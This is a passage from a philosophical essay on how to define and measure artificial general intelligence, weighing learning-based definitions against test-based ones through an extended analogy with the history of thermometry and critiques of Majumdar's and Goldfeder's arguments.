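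The composer is the weaker example. Nobody has a procedure for writing a great symphony, so composing is itself a way of coping with insufficient knowledge. The Resilient Expert is a real difficulty, because its abilities may come from a great deal of learning that it no longer needs to do. A navigator who knows every current in a bay does not seem to become less intelligent when there is nothing left to learn about the bay. Wang can reply that the navigator could still learn a different bay, but that reply doesn't work for a machine that has learned a great deal and can learn no more.

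Going by his 2022 paper, Wang would call such a machine's abilities "skill" or "expertise", which he says researchers should measure separately from intelligence. The paper is not a reply to the commentaries, but its distinction would let Crosby and Shevlin measure task success without making it part of the definition.

In his commentary, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, took up an older definition of intelligence by John McCarthy. *John McCarthy's definition of intelligence* gives it as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". A fixed program that achieves its goals could meet this definition without learning anything. The difficulty then lies in deciding what has goals, since whether a thermostat is trying to keep a room warm depends on how an observer chooses to regard it.

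Rapaport (2020), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, objected that Wang set out to define a field of research but produced only a theory of what intelligence is. The objection is fair if the goal is to describe what AI researchers study, but explaining what general intelligence is requires a theory of it.

### Language models with fixed weights

Xu concludes that typical machine-learning systems show intelligence during training but none in the test stage. A language model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, normally stay the same while people use it, so Xu's conclusion, taken literally, would mean that a chatbot is intelligent during training but not after its release.

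But a model with fixed weights can learn within a conversation. If someone invents a card game, explains it and corrects the model's mistakes, the model may play the fifth hand much better than the first. Both its performance and the stored text it uses to work out its next move have improved, so it meets both of Xu's conditions for adaptation. GPT-6 Astra did something harder when it worked out the rules of the ARC-AGI-3 games for itself. Wang objected in 2019 that deep learning has trouble learning step by step as new data arrive. That is still largely true of the weights, but much less true of learning within a conversation.

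Neither Wang nor Xu states how long the learning has to last. A model without added memory starts every conversation in the same state, which resembles Wang's description of computation, where a machine returns to its initial state after every run. In 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 no points for storing new memories, and a year later Forrester's analysts still found that Astra's learning lasted only for a session. But we do not usually say that people with severe amnesia have lost their intelligence if they can reason through an unfamiliar problem and then forget it.

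If software saves a model's notes and returns them the next day, the system we are judging is the model and its notes together, and that system no longer goes back to the same starting point. Wang's definition refers to an information-processing system and does not specify which part of it must change. This is consistent with Greg Brockman's view that the location of a memory is a detail, and more permissive than the definition from Hendrycks and colleagues, who require integrated memory.

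Whether notes are enough is partly a question of fact. A system that works for months will collect more notes than it can use, so it will need a way to select which to keep. It may also need skills that are hard to write down, as riding a bicycle is for people. A test over several months, with changing tasks, would show whether a model with notes keeps improving or levels off.

A chatbot largely meets two of Wang's other conditions, because it is finite and open to almost any request that someone can put into words. But it hardly works in real time in Wang's sense, because it usually deals with one message at a time and seldom has a deadline. Xu notes that not all researchers consider this condition essential.

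Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* discusses a 2026 comment in *Nature* that concluded current models are generally intelligent. A reader, Will Conner, replied that general intelligence plausibly requires a system to form new goals in new situations and pursue them adaptively, and that if so, language models could never have it, even in principle. Conner's requirement is close to Wang's, but his conclusion is too strong, at least for models combined with memory and software that lets them act on their own.

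### Why tests work on people

Like Chollet's definition, Wang's explains why the same exam can be good evidence of intelligence in a person and poor evidence in a machine. Suppose two pupils start a course knowing nothing and score 80 and 40 at the end. The first has learned twice as much in the same time. If two programs get those scores, the first may have had all its answers installed, while the second started from zero. Wang argues that people begin life with fairly similar abilities, so their later scores roughly indicate how fast they learn, whereas computers have no common starting point.

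Thórisson adds that the definition explains the kind of reaction McCorduck described, since software that only carries out its developers' methods is just software, whatever it can do. Xu similarly worries that developers might reach the levels of AGI by putting many special-purpose programs on one computer. Such a bundle would fail Morris and colleagues' tests of learning new skills, but they have not decided whether those tests are compulsory.

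The drawback is that Wang and Xu exclude some capable systems by definition. Xu adopts as an axiom that anything intelligent can learn, and considers it too intuitive to need further argument. But someone who thinks a brilliant machine that cannot learn is still intelligent would deny this axiom.

Suppose engineers switch off a machine's ability to learn. A minute later, it gives the same answers as before and can still explain them. It seems more natural to say that the machine has lost the means of becoming more capable than that it has lost its intelligence. If it can only repeat what it already knew, Wang's word "skill" may be good enough for what remains. But if it can still work through a problem it has never seen, using each step to decide on the next, it retains some of what Wang means by adaptation.

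## Arguments for and against letting tests define the concept

If engineers switch off a machine's ability to learn, anyone who doubts that it is still intelligent has to judge it by something other than its answers, because those have not changed. We seldom judge people this way. We call a colleague intelligent if they argue well, learn quickly and cope with surprises, even if we know nothing about their neurons, so it can seem unfair to ask more of a machine.

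### The argument from other people

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence*, the *Nature* comment that Will Conner was answering, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) judge machines by the standard we use for people. They look for more than superficial skill in many domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning. They sort the evidence into tiers and, as Erika Johnson explains in an account for the University of California, do not rely on a single decisive test. The lowest tier includes adequate conversation, the next includes olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problem solving, and the top tier consists of revolutionary discoveries, which few people ever make. They conclude that leading models have reached the first two tiers, and they do not require an AGI to surpass humans.

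In *AI and the human mind*, a reply in *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argued that this treats both people and language models as black boxes, when only people are. Nobody fully understands how human minds produce behaviour, but engineers built language models and know that they work by predicting pieces of text. Vannacci thinks this mechanism explains the models' behaviour, so there is no need to credit them with intelligence. On this view, to establish that a machine was an AGI, we would need evidence that its known mechanism could not fully account for what it did.

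Vannacci's condition is too strong. If neuroscientists explained everything people do in terms of neurons, nobody would conclude that people had never been intelligent. Under this condition, we could never recognise an AGI that we understood completely, however capable it was.

A better version of the objection uses Wang's point that the same exam result can be good evidence of intelligence in a person but poor evidence in a machine. A consistent judge must apply the same standard of evidence to both, but can reach different conclusions about them even when they behave alike.

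In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) argues that the reasoning is circular because engineers use the same tests to build a system and to evaluate it. This objection is serious for conversation tests and published exams, but weak for problems with no known solution. Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026) describes how Liam Price, an amateur, used ChatGPT to solve a 60-year-old Erdős problem in mathematics. The model supplied the main idea, and engineers could not have trained it on a solution that did not yet exist.

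In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus object that success on individual, often well-known tasks is not enough for general intelligence. They also criticise researchers for treating behaviour as decisive, since very different processes can produce similar behaviour. Yet they cite Legg and Hutter's entirely behavioural definition as an example of what AGI originally meant. Someone who defines intelligence by behaviour can agree with their complaint that benchmarks test too small a sample of behaviour.

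We judge other people's intelligence by their behaviour, which shows that behaviour is good evidence of intelligence but not that intelligence consists in behaviour. In Block's example, a chess player copies grandmasters' moves and so plays well without working out the moves.

### Thermometers before a theory of heat

A more practical argument for tests is that a young science may have to measure something before defining it. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the measurement of AI as nascent, without the formal foundations that physics and psychology have. Thermometry once lacked such foundations too. In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that each workman marked thermometers by his own standard, according to NYU lecture notes on the philosopher Hasok Chang's 2004 book *Inventing Temperature*.

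Thermometer makers needed fixed points, but boiling water was a less reliable one than it seemed. In the eighteenth century, even the best thermometers differed by several degrees Fahrenheit on the boiling point of water, according to Granados Mateo in *How scientists made temperature measurable*. Jean-André De Luc, a Genevan natural philosopher, spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to remove the air from it. The water then reached 112.2°C before it boiled, explosively. Steam at standard atmospheric pressure turned out to be a more reliable reference.

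Thermometers that agreed at the fixed points still gave different readings at temperatures in between. The NYU notes give an example in which a mercury thermometer reads 50°C, an alcohol thermometer 44°C and a water thermometer 26°C. To find out which is right, we would have to know how much each liquid expands as it gets hotter, but measuring that would require a thermometer we already trusted.

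De Luc tried to avoid this problem by mixing hot and cold water and calculating the expected temperature. At a calculated 40 degrees, the mercury thermometer read 38.6, the alcohol one 33.7 and the water one 19.2, so he preferred mercury. But his calculation assumed that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at any temperature, and the chemist John Dalton did not accept this.

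In the 1840s the French experimentalist Henri Victor Regnault tested only whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another when he varied how he made them. He relied on the principle that a real quantity has only one value in a given situation. At about 350°C, mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass differed by as much as 6.5 degrees, while air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within about 0.3 degrees of each other. The results favoured air thermometers but did not prove that they were right, and a thermometer filled with another gas differed from them by almost 3 degrees at around 320°C.

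The theory came from William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin. In 1854 he defined temperature by means of an ideal heat engine, one that wastes nothing through friction or leaking heat. If the engine takes in heat Q<sub>1</sub> at its hot end and gives off Q<sub>2</sub> at its cold end, the two temperatures have the same ratio as the two amounts of heat:

T<sub>1</sub>/T<sub>2</sub> = Q<sub>1</sub>/Q<sub>2</sub>

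An ideal engine that takes in 400 units of heat and gives off 300 works between temperatures in the ratio of 4 to 3, whatever substance it contains. Nobody can build such an engine, but Thomson and James Joule measured how real gases cool as they flow through a narrow opening, and used the results to calculate how far an air thermometer departs from the ideal scale. At 300°C the difference was about 0.4 degrees, according to the NYU notes.

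The corrections depended partly on readings from the kind of thermometer they were meant to correct. Chang calls this method epistemic iteration. Scientists start with a standard they cannot fully justify, use it to develop a better one, then use the better one to correct the first.

Chang's history is a good argument for testing AI systems without waiting for a theory. The philosopher Mariam Thalos similarly argues that showing that a quantity can be measured comes, in an important sense, before theorising about it. But Chang's history also counts against letting the instrument define the quantity. Someone who defined temperature as the reading on a mercury thermometer would have had to choose a kind of glass, and could never have discovered that thermometers made with that glass gave wrong readings.

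### What would play the part of thermodynamics?

AI researchers could apply Regnault's check today, and some tests would do badly. For example, GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended on the harness, much as a mercury thermometer's reading depended on the type of glass used.

Using a measure beyond the range where it was developed raises a similar problem. The potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of furnaces, where ordinary thermometers failed, by how much clay shrank. Chang, quoted in the NYU notes, concludes that the methods Wedgwood's critics preferred were no better established than Wedgwood's, and that their main strength was their agreement with each other. Researchers who give human intelligence tests to machines are also extending a measure in this way. Agreement among tests that rest on different assumptions would support the extension better than a high score on any one of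 them.

Kelvin's theory defined temperature without referring to any particular substance, and it let physicists calculate each thermometer's error. A comparable theory of general intelligence would define it without a list of tasks and explain why a given exam overrates one system and underrates another. Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence has the right form, but Leike and Hutter showed that its scores depend on the choice of reference machine, much as early temperature readings depended on the liquid in the thermometer.

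Hector Zenil of King's College London and colleagues have built a test based on a theory of randomness. Zenil told Nautilus that they consider superintelligence to be flawless at abstracting the key features of data and at predicting whatever is predictable. The test rated some newer language models below older ones. Either the newer models are worse in a way that other tests miss, or the test is wrong. One way to find out is to check whether its scores predict anything else, such as which models perform better on unfamiliar tasks.

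Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, give a small example of a useful theoretical quantity. They inferred a single number from a model's outputs and interpreted it as the model's degree of belief. For highly capable models, this number helped an observer predict the model's answers to new prompts. Generality could be useful in the same way if a number estimated from some tasks predicted success on very different ones.

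General intelligence may also be the wrong kind of thing for such a theory. *Measure Development and the Hermeneutic Task* (2018) accepts Chang's account of temperature but denies that it carries over fully to quality of life, because scientists can standardise the meaning of temperature but not that of quality of life. If what counts as intelligent depends on what people value, scientists may be unable to standardise the meaning of intelligence either.

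### A test that cannot be wrong

If being an AGI just means passing a certain test, nobody can discover that the test was wrong. The physicist Henry Margenau argued more generally in *Philosophical problems concerning the meaning of measurement in physics* (1958) that if measurements were beyond analysis, we could never ask which of two conflicting measurements is correct, yet scientists ask this all the time. AI researchers ask it too, as the ARC Prize Foundation did when it changed its human baseline.

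A defender of tests can reply that we define some things by decree without harm. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) gives the example of the metre, which its founders set as a fraction of the distance from the North Pole to the equator. They assumed that the Earth's flattening was 1/334, when it is about 1/298, so their metre was slightly shorter than they intended, but this hardly matters.

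A committee could decree that an AGI must score at least 90 per cent on a test, much as the founders of the metric system decreed the length of the metre. But the founders were choosing a unit for length, which people already understood, so we can say that they got the distance from the pole to the equator wrong. The committee's decree would not explain what the score measures.

Letting tests define the concept also produces a separate concept for each test, which was Hempel's objection to Bridgman. Under the "requirement of consistency" in Michigan Tech's notes on Hempel, two procedures can define the same term only if they give the same results wherever both apply. Tests of AGI sometimes give different results for the same system, so they can't all define the same term.

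In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, J. E. Aguilera Briones argues that Morris and colleagues, Hendrycks and colleagues, and Chollet are measuring three different quantities rather than making three estimates of one. That may well be right, since Chollet measures how efficiently a system learns and the others measure what it can do. But conflicting results alone would not prove it. In De Luc's day, mercury, alcohol and water thermometers gave conflicting readings, and someone could have argued from this that they measured three different quantities, even though all three measured temperature.

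### Success on tasks nobody has tried

People who ask whether a system is an AGI usually want to know how it will handle work it hasn't been tested on. They can't learn this from a definition that merely names a test. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) explains that the more abstract the conclusion drawn from a score, the stronger the conditions that must hold for it to be valid, and that stating those conditions takes theory.

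Many test designers do not say clearly what they are measuring. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) reports more results from the review of 445 language-model benchmarks that Reynolds cites. More than half of the benchmarks used a contested definition or gave none, and slightly less than half came with no argument or evidence that they were valid.

Random sampling lets a tester predict how well a system will perform without a theory of how it succeeds, but only on the collection of tasks sampled. If a system passes all of 300 tasks drawn at random from a large collection, we can be 95 per cent confident that it would fail no more than about 1 per cent of the collection. But nobody has a complete collection of the tasks an AGI might face, and new ones will arise. To extend the prediction to tasks outside the collection, we need a reason to think that they resemble the sampled tasks in whatever makes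 the system succeed.

### An essentially contested concept

Some writers doubt that any single theory can supply that reason, or that everyone would accept it as a theory of AGI. The philosopher W. B. Gallie called ideas such as art and democracy, over which competent people argue without end, "essentially contested concepts". Aguilera Briones thinks that AGI partly fits this category because "intelligent" praises as well as describes, it covers many abilities, its use can change with new cases, and the rival camps know that they disagree. He leaves open whether AGI meets Gallie's further condition that the rivals recognise a shared exemplar, and predicts only that more evidence about capabilities will not settle the dispute by itself.

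As a demonstration, Aguilera Briones checked one claim against several families of definition, using sources from 2024 and 2025. The claim was that current systems are AGIs because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only the definitions based on performance supported it. Those based on psychometric tests or learning efficiency did not, and the economic ones could not settle it without evidence that machines were replacing workers. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did all the scoring alone, so another assessor might get different results.

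The dispute over Astra fits the prediction, but it may have a simpler explanation. Agüera y Arcas and Legg mean different things by "AGI", and if they used a different term for each, they might have little left to argue about. The concept is contested in Gallie's sense only if they would still argue about which meaning deserved the term "AGI". People do have reasons to argue over the term, since declaring that AGI has arrived can affect company valuations and regulation.

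Even so, the argument shows at most that no definition will satisfy everyone. A definition can still explain a great deal. For example, people disagree about what makes a diet healthy, partly because they value different things, but physiologists can explain how salt affects blood pressure.

### Generality relative to a set of tasks

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, tries to prove mathematically that there is no absolute notion of AGI. On Majumdar's definition, a system can be an AGI only relative to a family of tasks, a probability for each task, a way of scoring, and a budget of time, memory and other resources. It must satisfy nine axioms. The axiom for breadth is

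P(score on a random task ≥ θ) ≥ 1 − δ

where θ is the pass mark and δ is the share of tasks that the system may fail. The other axioms require it to adapt to a task, benefit from earlier tasks, combine its skills, withstand small changes, pursue goals, use tools, judge its own chances of success and respect constraints.

Majumdar's definition includes the tasks, so the verdict is bound to depend on them. Majumdar proves that the verdict can change by taking a system that is good at one task and bad at another, and judging it in two worlds that each contain only one of those tasks. But nobody would call success in a one-task world general intelligence. The proof would be more convincing if it used two broad and equally reasonable collections of tasks that gave opposite verdicts. Splitting map reading into 50 tasks came close to showing this for the levels of Morris and colleagues, so Majumdar's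 conclusion is more plausible than the proof alone makes it.

Majumdar also claims that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can stop a system from being an AGI, but the proof works only for changes larger than the share of tasks that an AGI is allowed to fail. Suppose that share is 5 per cent and a system currently fails no tasks. If testers replace 1 per cent of the tasks with one that it cannot do, it fails 1 per cent and still qualifies. Replacing 6 per cent would disqualify it. A tiny change matters only to a system that is already close to the limit, as with any pass mark.

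According to another theorem, a system is not robust if some disturbance noticeably lowers its score on any share of the tasks, however small. The proof requires 1 ≤ 1 − δ, which is false unless δ is zero. If the axiom allows a disturbance to affect 5 per cent of tasks and it affects only 2 per cent, the system is still robust.

Majumdar claims that no computable procedure can certify an AGI. The claim relies on Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether it has a given kind of behaviour. But the theorem is about programs that may run for ever, and Majumdar's agents have limited budgets. No general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, but anyone can find out whether it stops within a million steps by running it for that many steps. Similarly, a tester with a finite list of tasks could run an agent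 on all of them.

Where Rice's theorem does apply, it rules out a method that is right about every program, but it still allows good evidence, or even a proof, about a particular one. One of Majumdar's own results supports testing by sample. It sets an upper limit on the expected gap between a system's average score on *n* sampled tasks and its average over the whole distribution. As long as the system has not absorbed too much information from the sample, the limit shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, so using four times as many tasks halves it.

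Majumdar is right that a forecast of AGI means little unless the forecaster says which tasks count. Legg's forecast of minimal AGI roughly meets this requirement, since it refers to the cognitive tasks that people can typically do.

### Are people general?

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue that even human intelligence is not general. They argue that evolution fitted people for tasks that mattered to survival, and that we feel general only because we cannot perceive our blind spots. For example, Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is good only by human standards, since computers play far better. They conclude that definitions of AGI modelled on people are inconsistent. They also consider definitions that cover every computable task infeasible, because the no-free-lunch theorem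 implies that no method is best for every problem.

Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They argued that a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answered that real people have limited memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

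The claim about the fraction is right, but the conclusion follows only if "general" means "able to do everything", which it rarely does. A general practitioner cannot perform heart surgery but has a more general practice than a heart surgeon. Carlsen's weakness against computers concerns how well people perform, not how many kinds of things they can do. Also, infeasibility is a fault in an engineering goal but not in a theoretical definition. Kelvin, for example, defined temperature using an engine that nobody can build.

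Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", which can learn to outperform people at anything important that people do, and can also do useful things that people cannot. They would measure it by how fast a system adapts to new tasks, which is close to Chollet's proposal. But someone has to decide which tasks are important, so this definition also depends on a choice of tasks.

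### Vague borders

*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post about the *Nature* comment, calls human-level intelligence a tangle of related abilities, so AI may have it in one sense and lack it in another. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, has compared AGI to a region with vague borders. Nobody can say exactly where the Alps begin, for example, but Mont Blanc is certainly in them and Amsterdam is not, and travellers from Amsterdam can tell that they are getting closer.

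A vague concept is good enough for many purposes. Scott Alexander says in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, and he doesn't need a definition of intelligence to say so. *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* objects to the assumption that intelligence lies on a single scale with equal steps, but Alexander's comparison does not require such a scale, because a system that is better than another at nearly everything ranks higher under almost any reasonable weighting of abilities.

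Alexander also predicts that AI will eventually exceed human intelligence. The lack of a single scale matters more for this claim, because a model may prove theorems that few mathematicians could prove and still misinterpret what its user wants. Whether it exceeds human intelligence overall depends on how much each ability counts.

Some people disagree about AGI because they use the term for different things, not because it is vague. Agüera y Arcas and Legg disagree in this way. A more precise border for the Alps could help two hikers agree on whether a foothill belongs to them, but not if one hiker means the Alps in Europe and the other means the Southern Alps of New Zealand.

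Some purposes require an exact threshold. A government that subsidises Alpine farmers has to decide which farms qualify, and a contract that refers to AGI has to specify what counts as AGI. An arbitrary threshold can serve these purposes, as long as nobody mistakes it for a discovery about the Alps or AGI.

A theoretical definition does not have to be sharp. The collision of tectonic plates explains why the Alps exist without settling exactly where they end. Acidity, defined as a tendency to give up protons, also comes in degrees. A theory of general intelligence could likewise explain why some systems cope with new problems and others do not, without settling how much of that ability a system needs to count as an AGI.
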